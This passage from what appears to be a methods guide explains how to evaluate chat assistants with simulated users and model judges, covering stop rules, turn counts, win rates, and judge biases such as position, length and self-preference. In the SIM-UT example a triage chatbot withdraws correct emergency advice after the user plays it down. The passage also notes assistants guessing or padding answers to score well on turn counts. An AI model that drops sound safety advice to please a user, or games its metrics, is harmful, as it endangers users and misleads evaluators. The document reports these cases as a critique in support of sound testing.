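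The results for learned profiles are more informative, because those assistants had to work out the user's preferences from conversations. They show that the system recovers information from the profile and that this information helps it pass the stop rule, but not that real people would be satisfied sooner. Wang and colleagues don't report comparing the stop rule with human judgement. The volunteers had described themselves, so they could have judged whether the ideal responses were what they wanted. Wang and colleagues also say that their data suits Chinese users best, since native Chinese speakers collected it.

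### Conversations that never finish

A loop that ends only when the simulated user is satisfied gives no turn count for users the assistant never satisfies. Suppose two assistants each talk to ten simulated users, with a cap of 8 turns per conversation.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 6 of 10, each at turn 2 | 9 of 10, each at turn 3 |
| Average turns, satisfied users only | 2.0 | 3.0 |
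| Average turns, counting each failure as 8 | (6 × 2 + 4 × 8) / 10 = 4.4 | (9 × 3 + 1 × 8) / 10 = 3.5 |

Assistant A looks faster only when the average leaves out the four users it failed. Leaving out failed users can even improve an assistant's score when the assistant gets worse. If it starts failing a user it used to satisfy at turn 5, that 5 drops out of the average and the assistant looks faster.

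Counting a failure as 8 turns is only a convention, since those users would have needed more than 8 and some might never have been satisfied. The choice of cap also affects which assistant scores better. With a cap of 5, both average 3.2 turns, and with a cap of 4, A is ahead again, with 2.8 turns to B's 3.1. Using the median doesn't solve the problem, since it is 2 for A and 3 for B even with the failures included.

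For this reason, the success rate belongs beside the average: 60% for A and 90% for B, at any cap of 3 or more. The share of users satisfied by each turn is more informative still. By turn 2, A has satisfied 60% of its users and B none; from turn 3 on, the figures are 60% and 90%. A is therefore the better choice for people who will leave after two turns, and B for people who will stay for a third. (Ten users are too few for a real test. The 95% intervals run from about 31% to 83% for A and from 60% to 98% for B.)

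*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a test of coding assistants based on recorded sessions with real users, combines success and conversation length in one number. It multiplies the success score by (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1), where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent three and the simulated user sends seven, the factor is 4/8, and a success score of 0.8 becomes 0.4. This avoids penalising an assistant for a task that also took a real person many messages. But an assistant that succeeds slowly can get the same score as one that fails quickly, so the combined score doesn't replace the success rate.

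*SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical triage chatbots, caps conversations at 10 turns. *IDA-Bench* (2025), which tests data analysis, allows 30 interactions between user and assistant, and *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests chatbots that teach patients leaving hospital, allows 100. An average that counts each failed conversation as having reached the cap therefore means something different in each test. In *SIM-UT*, a conversation can also end early because the chatbot hands the user over to a clinician. That may be the right decision, or it may mean that the chatbot couldn't answer, so a tester should count these endings separately.

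The share of unfinished conversations also depends on which model plays the user. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, ran 8,000 conversations between each of 12 simulators and the same assistant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 21.8% of its conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol 49.8%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B 91.1%. A tester who replaced DeepSeek with Qwen would see the share of unfinished conversations fall from 78% to 9% without changing the assistant.

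Gul and colleagues trained their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, to end conversations at the right time. During training, it gained 0.2 points for ending a conversation after it had stated every part of its request, and lost 0.2 for ending it sooner. It ended 82.8% of conversations when trained with this reward and 32.6% without it. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the assistant's answers, so when UserLM-2.0 ends a conversation, it has finished asking but isn't necessarily satisfied.

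### Whether simulated users stop when people would

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared a stop rule with human judgement in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their simulated user asks an ambiguous factual question with one meaning in mind, then accepts or corrects each answer. Annotators read the conversations, along with the intended meaning, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them.

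| | Simulated user satisfied | Simulated user not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| People satisfied | 64 | 10 |
| People not satisfied | 7 | 8 |

They agreed on 72 of 89 conversations, or 81%. But people were satisfied in 74 of the 89, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would have agreed with them 83% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.37.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the simulated user continues too long more often than it stops too early, since it rejected ten answers that people accepted and wrongly accepted seven. In six of the ten rejections, the answer looked fine but conflicted with the intended meaning, so the simulated user may have been right. The seven wrong acceptances are more worrying, because people rejected only 15 answers in all. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose the conversations to include a mix of outcomes,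 so the error rates in an ordinary test may be different. People also disagreed with each other when eight annotators judged the same ten conversations. They were unanimous on six and evenly split on one.

A lenient stop rule can hide most of the difference between two assistants. Suppose a strong assistant satisfies half of the remaining users at each turn and a weak one satisfies a fifth. With a perfect stop rule and no cap, they need 2 and 5 turns on average. Now suppose the rule also accepts 40% of unsatisfactory replies. The chance of stopping at each turn becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 for the strong assistant and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 for the weak one, and the averages drop to 1.4 and 1.9. The gap shrinks from three turns to half a turn, and about 60% of the users counted as satisfied with the weak assistant are not. A rule that is too strict distorts the comparison less. If it rejects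 the same share of good replies from both assistants, it lengthens both averages by the same factor, though it pushes more conversations to the cap.

Other studies compare when simulated and real users stop, without measuring whether the user was satisfied. Naous and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a simulator finds most of the real endings and adds few false ones. Out of 100, GPT-4o scored 1.4, GPT-4o-mini 15.3 and the original UserLM 63.5. But real users usually leave without giving feedback, so a simulator that stops at the same moment may be imitating someone who was satisfied or someone who gave up.

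In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, both people and simulated users decided for themselves when to stop. Their conversations were about equally long for travel (5.1 turns for people and 5.0 for simulated users) and for recipes (4.2 and 4.1). For gifts, however, people took 4.3 turns and simulated users 3.2, and for learning a skill, 4.1 and 2.8. A developer therefore can't correct simulated turn counts by multiplying them all by the same factor. (The two groups' different assistants may again explain part of the gap.)

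Turn counts can hide differences in how well a chatbot serves different groups, because conversations of similar length can have different outcomes. *Lost in Simulation* found that conversations in a shop service test averaged 16.2 turns with simulated users and between 14.3 and 16.3 with various groups of people. Among participants in the United States, speakers of Standard American English averaged 15.0 turns and speakers of African American Vernacular English averaged 14.9, but the assistant completed 50.6% of the tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second.

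### Users who never lose patience

If the simulated user can't give up, an assistant that takes seven turns to understand a request is scored as a slow success, even though many real people would have left at turn 3.

In the matchmaking study by Chen, 25.1% of messages from real parents who never bought the service expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated messages. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' service assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who kept cooperating when it made errors. Such patience would also raise the share of users who count as satisfied before the cap.

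Some newer tests let the simulated user give up. In *SWE-WhatIf*, the user has a list of requests, and a language model checks each one after every reply. The user abandons a request if the assistant makes no progress on it for several turns. The conversation ends when no requests are open, or when nothing on the list changes for several turns in a row. The user can therefore be satisfied on two requests and abandon a third, which a single yes-or-no check can't record.

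*One Battle After Another* (2025) tests how well models follow instructions over a long conversation. It uses a patience score that loses a point with each failure and returns to full with each success, so the conversation ends only after several failures in a row. More turns therefore mean a better result in this test. The formula printed in the paper swaps these two cases, so anyone who copies it will end conversations after a run of successes.

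### What a turn costs the user

Counting turns gives an assistant a reason to guess what the user wants instead of asking. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability p, and a single correction fixes a wrong guess. Guessing then takes 1 turn if right and 2 if wrong, or 2 − p on average, while asking first always takes 2. Guessing therefore scores better even if the assistant is right only one time in ten. Asking took fewer turns in the trip example because one message collected several facts that the user would otherwise have corrected one at a time.

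Guessing is sometimes better than asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that estimates whether a question is worth the burden on the user, and it asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. Their users asked factual questions, where a wrong answer wastes only a few seconds. If the assistant books a flight or deletes a file, a wrong guess can do much more harm than a question, but both add one turn to the count. A tester can count questions and corrections separately and add a separate penalty for wrong actions.

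An assistant can also save turns by giving longer answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked two models who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. GPT-5.4-mini named the actor in the 1947 film, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors in the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. A user who meant the remake would be satisfied after one turn with Gemini but need a second with GPT. However, everyone who meant the 1947 film would have to read Gemini's list to find one name. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that their own scoring favours this approach because it doesn't penalise length as long as the answer stays on topic.

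Their assistant does take length into account when it chooses what to write. A message carries no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 100 words, a 150-word message has a penalty of 0.5. A tester could add a similar penalty to the turn count, or report how many words the user had to read. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, the turn count misses most of the difference in length between people's conversations and simulated ones. People's conversations had 16% more turns but about three times as much text from the assistant, roughly 5,800 tokens against 1,900.

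### Tasks where shorter is not better

The maths tutor that gives a full solution instead of a hint can end the conversation in one turn, while a tutor that gives hints may need four. If the stop rule checks only whether the student has the answer, the first tutor scores better. Counting turns suits companionship even less, because someone who enjoys talking has no reason to finish early. If a guarded user like the one in the last section, who takes several exchanges to open up, is satisfied by turn 2, the conversation has probably not got beyond small talk.

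*DischargeBench* sets a minimum session length. A supervising model decides when the session is complete, but the program ignores that decision until the conversation has reached ten turns. This prevents a session from ending after the opening exchange, before the chatbot has taught the patient anything. Reaching ten turns doesn't show that the patient has learned anything. That would require testing what the patient remembers.

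Satisfying a user quickly can also be dangerous. In an example from *SIM-UT*, a triage chatbot correctly tells the simulated user to seek emergency care. The user plays down the symptom without adding any medical information, and the chatbot immediately withdraws its advice. If that user is then satisfied, the conversation will count as a quick success when scored by number of turns.

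## Comparing two assistants by win rate

If two assistants both satisfy the simulated traveller on turn 2, they get the same turn count, even when one plan is much better than the other. A developer can find out which is better by having a judge compare them directly:

1. The simulated user talks to assistant A and then, with the same goal, hidden facts and profile, to assistant B.
2. A judge that doesn't know which assistant is which reads both conversations and picks a winner or declares a tie.
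3. The developer repeats this with many goals and profiles and adds up the results.

A tie usually counts as half a win:

Win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Suppose A wins 46 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 34. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is (46 + 10) / 100, or 56%. Some developers drop the ties instead, which gives 46 / 80, or 57.5%. The gap grows with the number of ties. With 24 wins, 60 ties and 16 losses, the two figures are 54% and 60%, so anyone publishing a win rate should state how they counted ties.

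The number of ties also depends on the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four model families that declared ties 3.4% of the time on average. They excluded Falcon 40B, a judge from a fifth family, partly because it declared ties 88.5% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, no assistant can score above 56% with that many ties.

The 95% interval for the 56% in the example runs from about 47% to 65%. It includes 50%, so the 100 comparisons don't settle which assistant is better. A sign test, which drops the ties, leads to the same conclusion, because 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 46 to 34 about 22% of the time. *SWE-WhatIf*, the test based on recorded coding sessions, uses sign tests for its win rates. If A's true win rate is 56%, with the same share of ties, a developer needs about 430 comparisons for an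 80% chance that the interval excludes 50%.

### Several turns of one conversation

These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent. Suppose the 100 comparisons come from 20 conversations, with a verdict at each of five turns. A user who likes A's tone on turn 1 will probably like it on turn 2, so the second verdict adds little information. If verdicts within a conversation correlate at 0.3, the 100 comparisons carry only as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45, independent ones, and the interval widens to between 43% and 69%.

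Turns in the same conversation are related, so the usual way to estimate the uncertainty in a win rate is to resample whole conversations. From a set of 20 conversations, a program draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, keeps all five turns of each, and recalculates the win rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, calculated their intervals this way in a study with 283 people. The same problem arises when a developer runs one profile many times, because ten conversations with the same simulated nurse provide less information than conversations with ten different users.

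### From pairs to a ranking

With more than two assistants, developers usually turn the pairwise results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each assistant a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two strengths, and a program finds the values that make the observed results most likely. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each has odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the model, these odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Not every pair has to be compared, which saves money when there are many assistants. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the strengths ran from 0.190 for Qwen's answers to −0.182 for Yi's, so the predicted chance of Qwen beating Yi is about 59%.

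A single scale can't represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) lists such circles and verdicts that change from run to run among the known faults of model judges. It argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for the ranking, because the two replies are close in quality. This is reassuring for someone ranking ten very different assistants, but less so for a team comparing this week's version with last week's, since most of its comparisons will be close.

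### What the judge compares

Replay is the design that needs the least computation. In WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, both assistants receive a recorded conversation up to the user's latest message, and each writes the next reply. Each conversation has a checklist averaging 11.4 items, and Suh and colleagues count the assistant that satisfies more items as the winner. Both assistants respond to the same user messages, so differences in the user's behaviour can't affect the result.

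However, the recorded history can affect the result. *TurnFlow* found that verdicts move toward those of the model that produced the recording, so a history written by one of the two assistants being compared is a poor choice. The quality of the history also matters. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) took five long role-playing conversations, kept the user's messages, and rewrote the character's side in a good version and a degraded one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good history and below it after the degraded one. Part of the effect came from the judge, which scored the same weak reply lower after a good history because the contrast was sharper.

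In a live simulation, each assistant has its own conversation with the simulated user. This is closer to real use, but the user may reveal different things to each assistant, which makes the conversations harder to compare. Suppose assistant A asks the nurse about pace, learns that her sister is ill and plans short days. Assistant B doesn't ask, so the illness never comes up and its packed itinerary looks fine in the transcript. A judge that reads only the transcripts may prefer B's fuller plan. The developer can prevent this by also giving the judge the hidden facts.

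Chance also makes the two users differ, since the simulated nurse may be curt in one conversation and chatty in the other. Chen and colleagues reduce this variation in *TurnFlow* by having fixed rules decide what the user does next, while a language model only chooses the words. Two assistants that miss the same fact should then get the same correction. *SWE-WhatIf* runs each agent twice on every task and compares each run of one with each run of the other. Another check is to enter the same assistant as both A and B. If the judge often declares a clear winner, much of the difference it finds in other comparisons is probably noise too.

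*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts both before and after the conversations diverged. Each of 530 people sent one opening message to four versions of a Llama model and chose the best reply, then continued a separate conversation with each version and ranked all four. The most popular version, which the researchers had trained partly on each person's own past ratings, was about 1.5 times as likely as the original model to be the favourite after one reply and 1.7 times as likely after the whole conversation. Both verdicts put the versions in the same order. If they disagree in a simulated test, the developer knows to look at how the conversations diverged.

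In a third design, which Suh and colleagues used with people, both assistants reply to every message, the user picks the better reply, and the conversation continues from it. The two replies always share the same history, and each conversation gives several comparisons. But after the first turn, the losing assistant has to continue from the other's reply. If assistant A wins most turns, the later ones mainly test how well assistant B can continue a conversation that A has shaped. This design may also disadvantage an assistant that asks questions. If the user prefers a full itinerary to "who's going with you?", the assistant that asked never gets to use the answer.

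### Position bias

Model judges became popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of questions on which experts had compared pairs of answers. The main result, from Zheng and colleagues, was that GPT-4 agreed with people in 80–85% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other (81–82%), as cited in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Zheng and colleagues also found that judges were biased by an answer's position and length, and by whether they had written it themselves.

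Agreement on MT-Bench has hardly improved since then. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on it, including models from early 2026. The best agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was never higher than 0.51. Much of this gap may come from judges picking winners where the experts saw none, because the percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie and the kappa probably includes them. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but even if a judge would be right a third of the time by chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77.

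Position bias is a tendency to prefer the reply in a particular position, whatever it contains. To measure it, a tester shows the judge every pair in both orders. Without the bias, each position should win half the time. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the share was within half a percentage point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but differed from 50% by 8 points for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. They switched off the models' reasoning, which may have affected the results. Running the same comparison again doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B had the most position bias of the 21 models tested, yet it was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs again.

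A tester can also count how often reversing the order changes the winner. This flip rate varies greatly with the material, even for the same judge. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had a flip rate of 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. On one dataset of long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the model chose the same position in both orders 78.7% of the time. Complete conversations are also long, so a developer comparing two of them should expect more flips than with short answers.

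The favoured position varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries and found 908 comparisons in which its verdict depended on the order. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. On MT-Bench, the same model was off by only 4 points. GPT-4o, playing the user in *PRISM-X*, instead favoured the assistant listed first, ranking it best of four 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time. People ranked the assistant in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time.

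The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This removes the advantage of position but discards information. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, which used older open-weight judges, 55.4% of pairs reversed. Random guessing can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks A with probability p regardless of order gives two different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Suppose A deserves to win 70% of comparisons and a random 55% of them reverse. If a tie counts as half a win, the reported win rate is 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 50%, or 59%, so A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 9.

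*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of that information by using the judge's stated confidence to settle reversals. This works only if a judge is less confident when position has swayed it. *OSCAR* (2026) adds position to the Bradley–Terry model, with a separate effect for each judge. Without this addition, a biased judge may look like one that can't tell good replies from bad. *OSCAR*'s formula for replies of similar quality implies that a judge that picks the first of two equally good replies 73% of the time would appear about a fifth less sensitive to quality than it is.

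### Length bias

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer replies even when the extra text adds nothing. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges for this bias by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, which suggests that the bias has almost disappeared. However, they warn that they used only one set of instructions and one way of measuring length, and tests that deliberately change a reply's length have found larger effects.

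*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions of the same answers. Three judges clearly preferred the longer version, Claude leaned toward the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter version was missing part of the answer, all of them usually chose the complete one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that they penalised obvious padding. An added clause that sounded authoritative but had no content misled the biased judges, while the strongest models were close to neutral.

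A preference for length may not always be an error, because people have it too. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in the first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a person would choose it. At that rate, a reply 53 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would win 56% of comparisons, the same share as assistant A in the example. The replies were only about 300 characters long, so the effect per character is probably smaller for longer ones.

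To control for length, a developer adds the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model and calculates what the win rate would be if both assistants wrote equally long replies. After Kirk and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their human results, the version trained on people's own ratings still had a significant lead over the original model. The version given a description of the user in its prompt wrote the shortest replies and had ranked below the original, but after the adjustment it was no longer significantly worse. The unadjusted win rate better predicts which assistant people will choose, while the adjusted rate shows whether an assistant has an advantage besides length. A team that sees only the unadjusted rate may make its assistant wordier.

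### Self-preference

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model that prefers its own reply may be right. Yang and colleagues tried to control for quality by having two other models score the replies and keeping only pairs of nearly equal quality. For each of 20 judges, they compared how often it chose its own reply with how often it chose a given reply by another model, counting only choices that stayed the same when the order of the replies was swapped. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own replies 74% of the time, against 43% for other models' replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly disfavoured themselves, so a developer can't assume the direction of a judge's bias.

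*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for much of the self-preference in earlier studies. Judges often vote for their own wrong answers, but mostly on questions they find hard, where they may also misjudge other models' answers. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, the judge voted for it almost as often. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B was still 19 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. Most of the judges tested were older models.

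Judges can also favour other models from the same developer. Awuni and colleagues found that Qwen judges gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62% and other families' answers an average of 46%. Judges from the other families also rated Qwen's answers highly, at 54.4%, so the bias is the difference between 62% and 54.4%, or 7.6 points. Yi judges gave Yi's answers about the same win rate as everyone else's, but the other judges rated Yi's answers much lower, so the bias was again 7.6 points. The average across the four families was 6.7 points. Familiarity may explain part of this, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token.

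Using judges from several developers reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If one judge in a panel of three comes from A's family and none from B's, a bias of 6.7 points still adds about 2.2 points to A's win rate. Awuni and colleagues found that the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public ranking of models, is about half that, at 1.09 points. They also found that changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Leaving out judges related to either assistant is safer. A mixed panel may still favour longer replies or replies in a particular position, since judges from different developers can share those biases.

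Yang and colleagues also reduced self-preference by having judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The winner on most of these criteria won overall. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained.

### What a win rate hides

A win rate doesn't show how much better the winner is. If assistant A's plans are always slightly better than assistant B's, A wins 100% of comparisons, the same as if B's plans were useless. In *PRISM-X*, one version was 1.7 times as likely as the original to rank first, but its ratings were only 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale. On WildBench, Suh and colleagues report that one assistant had a 68% win rate, though it satisfied 61.5% of checklist items and its rival satisfied 51.1%.

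A win rate doesn't show whether either assistant was any good. When the judge only marks each conversation as a pass or a fail, the win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two pass rates. In *TurnFlow*, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5 both passed 92% of the scenarios that required them to keep track of several constraints, which gives a win rate of 50%. In scenarios where the user kept asking for details of a plan that no longer made sense, MiniMax-M3 passed 19.3% and GLM-5 passed 16.7%, which gives MiniMax-M3 a win rate of 51.3%. The win rates are almost the same, although both models passed nearly all of the first set and failed most of the second. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing the pass rates too, or by letting the judge choose between "both good" and "both bad" instead of a single tie.

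An average win rate can hide a group of users who consistently prefer the losing assistant. Itzhak and colleagues had model judges compare answers to programming problems from the point of view of four invented users. GPT-5.1's win rate against the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 3% for a beginner, 1% for an intermediate learner, 8% for an AI researcher and 91% for an advanced developer. The model judging as the beginner tended to prefer the smaller model's longer, tutor-like explanations. GPT-5.1's overall win rate is 26% if the four users count equally, but 74% on the same verdicts if 80% of the users are advanced developers.

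When Itzhak and colleagues also rewrote the problems as each user might have put them, GPT-5.1's win rates became 77%, 55%, 43% and 58%, and it won overall. A small check with six annotators supported the judges' verdicts on the original problems but was inconclusive on the rewritten ones. The experiment covered only single answers about code. Even so, a win rate means little unless readers know the mix of user profiles it is based on. If developers publish a separate win rate for each profile, readers can weight the results by their own mix of users.

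## Scoring helpfulness and satisfaction on a scale

A developer can have a judge rate each reply or conversation on its own instead of comparing two assistants. The scale usually runs from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. The judge's prompt contains the text to rate, any background the developer adds, and a rubric describing what each score means. The judge returns a score, often with a sentence of explanation, and the developer averages the scores.

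What a score measures depends on the rubric. The table condenses two rubrics from *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Model judges used the first, and the people who had held the conversations used the second.

| Score | The judges' rubric | The users' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant, misleading or unusable | Very dissatisfied; no help |
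| 2 | Meets a small part of the need; vague | Dissatisfied; not enough to decide on |
| 3 | Meets part of the need, with obvious gaps | Neutral; some ideas, too little detail |
| 4 | Clear and usable, with minor gaps | Satisfied and helped, but it could be better |
| 5 | Specific, complete and ready to use | Very satisfied; no obviously better reply |

The researchers meant the first rubric to predict satisfaction, but it mostly describes the quality of a reply, so it measures helpfulness. Suppose the nurse from the earlier examples asks whether she and her sister can spend two weeks in Manhattan on $6,300. The assistant replies that a hotel at $400 a night would cost $5,600, which leaves $50 a day for everything else, and suggests one week instead. A judge would probably give this reply a 5 on the first rubric, but the nurse, who wanted two weeks, might give it a 3 on the second. If the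 assistant had told her that two weeks sounded wonderful and left out the calculations, the judge might have given it a 3 and the nurse a 5.

Published scores often blur this distinction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports "human satisfaction" for real coding conversations, but a DeepSeek model assigned the scores using criteria adapted from WildBench, with manual reviews as a check. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) includes helpfulness in its criteria for satisfaction, along with tone, responsiveness, clarity and fit to the user's style, but excludes task success.

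### What the judge sees and whose part it plays

A judge that reads the whole conversation, rather than only the last reply, can tell if the assistant has already asked for the budget three times. If the judge also has the user's hidden goal, it can check whether the user achieved that goal.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared two judging prompts on about 3,700 conversations between simulated customers and service assistants. Under the first, the judge played a supervisor and saw the customer's goal and everything the assistant did in the company's systems. Under the second, it played a shopper, saw only the messages, and rated how the conversation felt. An automatic check found that 40.2% of the tasks had failed. Among conversations that got a good score, the failure rate was 20.0% with the supervisor prompt and 32.7% with the shopper prompt. Given one successful and one failed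 conversation, the judge scored the successful one higher 73% of the time with the supervisor prompt and 49% of the time with the shopper prompt, which is about the same as chance.

People did no better than the shopper prompt. Three annotators rated 150 of the conversations, and 57.5% of those they found satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. In the most extreme case, the conversation broke off in the middle of the task, but the annotators still gave it 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating for any of the assistants that the researchers had deliberately degraded. (The automatic check may be partly to blame for the overall mismatch, since human customers in the τ-bench experiment described earlier judged most of its "failures" successful.)

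A developer who wants to know how customers feel should use something like the shopper prompt, and one who wants to know whether customers got their bookings changed should use the supervisor prompt. The two prompts differ in role, evidence and wording, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most, though Bodhwani and colleagues think it is the evidence.

But the role alone can change a model's judgment. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether an argument would change someone's mind, either as that person or as an observer. All eight were harder to persuade as observers. A model that plays the customer may also give higher satisfaction scores than one that observes, although the study measured persuasion rather than satisfaction.

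A model that rates in character can also be stricter if its character has specific preferences. In *PersonaCUABench*, where the simulated user rates the assistant it has just used, 62.7% of fully completed tasks got the top score when the user had a profile, compared with 84.1% when the user had no profile and the request was the original instruction. Some of the difference must come from the requests, because users with profiles added conditions, such as confirming a price before sending an offer.

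Rating a user's satisfaction is harder for an observer than for the user, even when the observer is human. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) had outsiders rate how satisfied the user of a recommendation chatbot was. A single annotator's rating had a reliability of only 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and pooling several annotators raised it to 0.69. A developer who checks a judge against one outside annotator is therefore comparing it mostly with noise.

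### Why scores run high and bunch together

Leniency means giving higher scores than the text deserves, and bunching means using only a few points of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured both in 12 open-weight judges, which are now old. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and had the judges rate every reply separately. On a ten-point scale, preferred replies often averaged above 8, and two of the judges gave even the rejected replies an average between 7 and 8. The researchers attribute the high scores to judges having nothing to compare a reply to, since most replies from a modern model look good on their own.

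When scores bunch together, replies often tie. On the five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs, gave both replies the same score in 42.5%, and scored the rejected reply higher in 7.4%. On the ten-point scale, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. The longer scale broke many of the ties, but it put more than a quarter of the newly separated pairs in the wrong order.

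The scores also vary when the same judge rates the same reply again. Over ten runs, even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40–50% of the time. A one-point change is large when nearly all scores are 7, 8 or 9.

Girrbach and colleagues reduce both problems by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each, instead of using the single score it writes. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 3 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.7. Both replies would usually get a 4, but their weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.7. For most judges, this method identified the better reply at least as often as ordinary ratings, and up to five percentage points more often. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and it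 doesn't make a lenient judge stricter.

Some judge models are much more lenient than others. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), five judges applied the same rubric to the same 500 simulated conversations per assistant. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of its conversations with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 58.6% with Gemma 4 31B, although all five judges ranked it first of 17 assistants. Developers therefore can't compare pass rates from different judges, even if the ranking is fairly stable. They also can't tell from these figures which judge is right, because no people scored the conversations.

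The scale itself may cause much of this spread. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models judge security reports they knew to be correct. With a yes-or-no checklist, the judges differed by only a few percentage points. With a general five-point scale and a pass mark of 5, Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. The models mostly agreed on what a report contained but not on how good it had to be to earn a 5. Laskar and colleagues also set their pass mark on scales, requiring at least 4 out of 5 on two of them.

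Judges do not always score too high. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges scored user experience about twice as high as people did, but *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, describes models that avoid both ends of the scale. Subtracting a point from every score is therefore not a safe correction without human ratings for comparison.

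Reordering or relabeling the levels of a rubric can also change the scores judges give, as *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found. The paper recommends listing the best score first, using letters or Roman numerals instead of Arabic numerals, and supplying an answer that deserves full marks. Supplying such an answer suits exam questions better than satisfaction because, as with the ideal responses in *AI PERSONA*, the judge may mark down a different reply that the user would have liked just as much.

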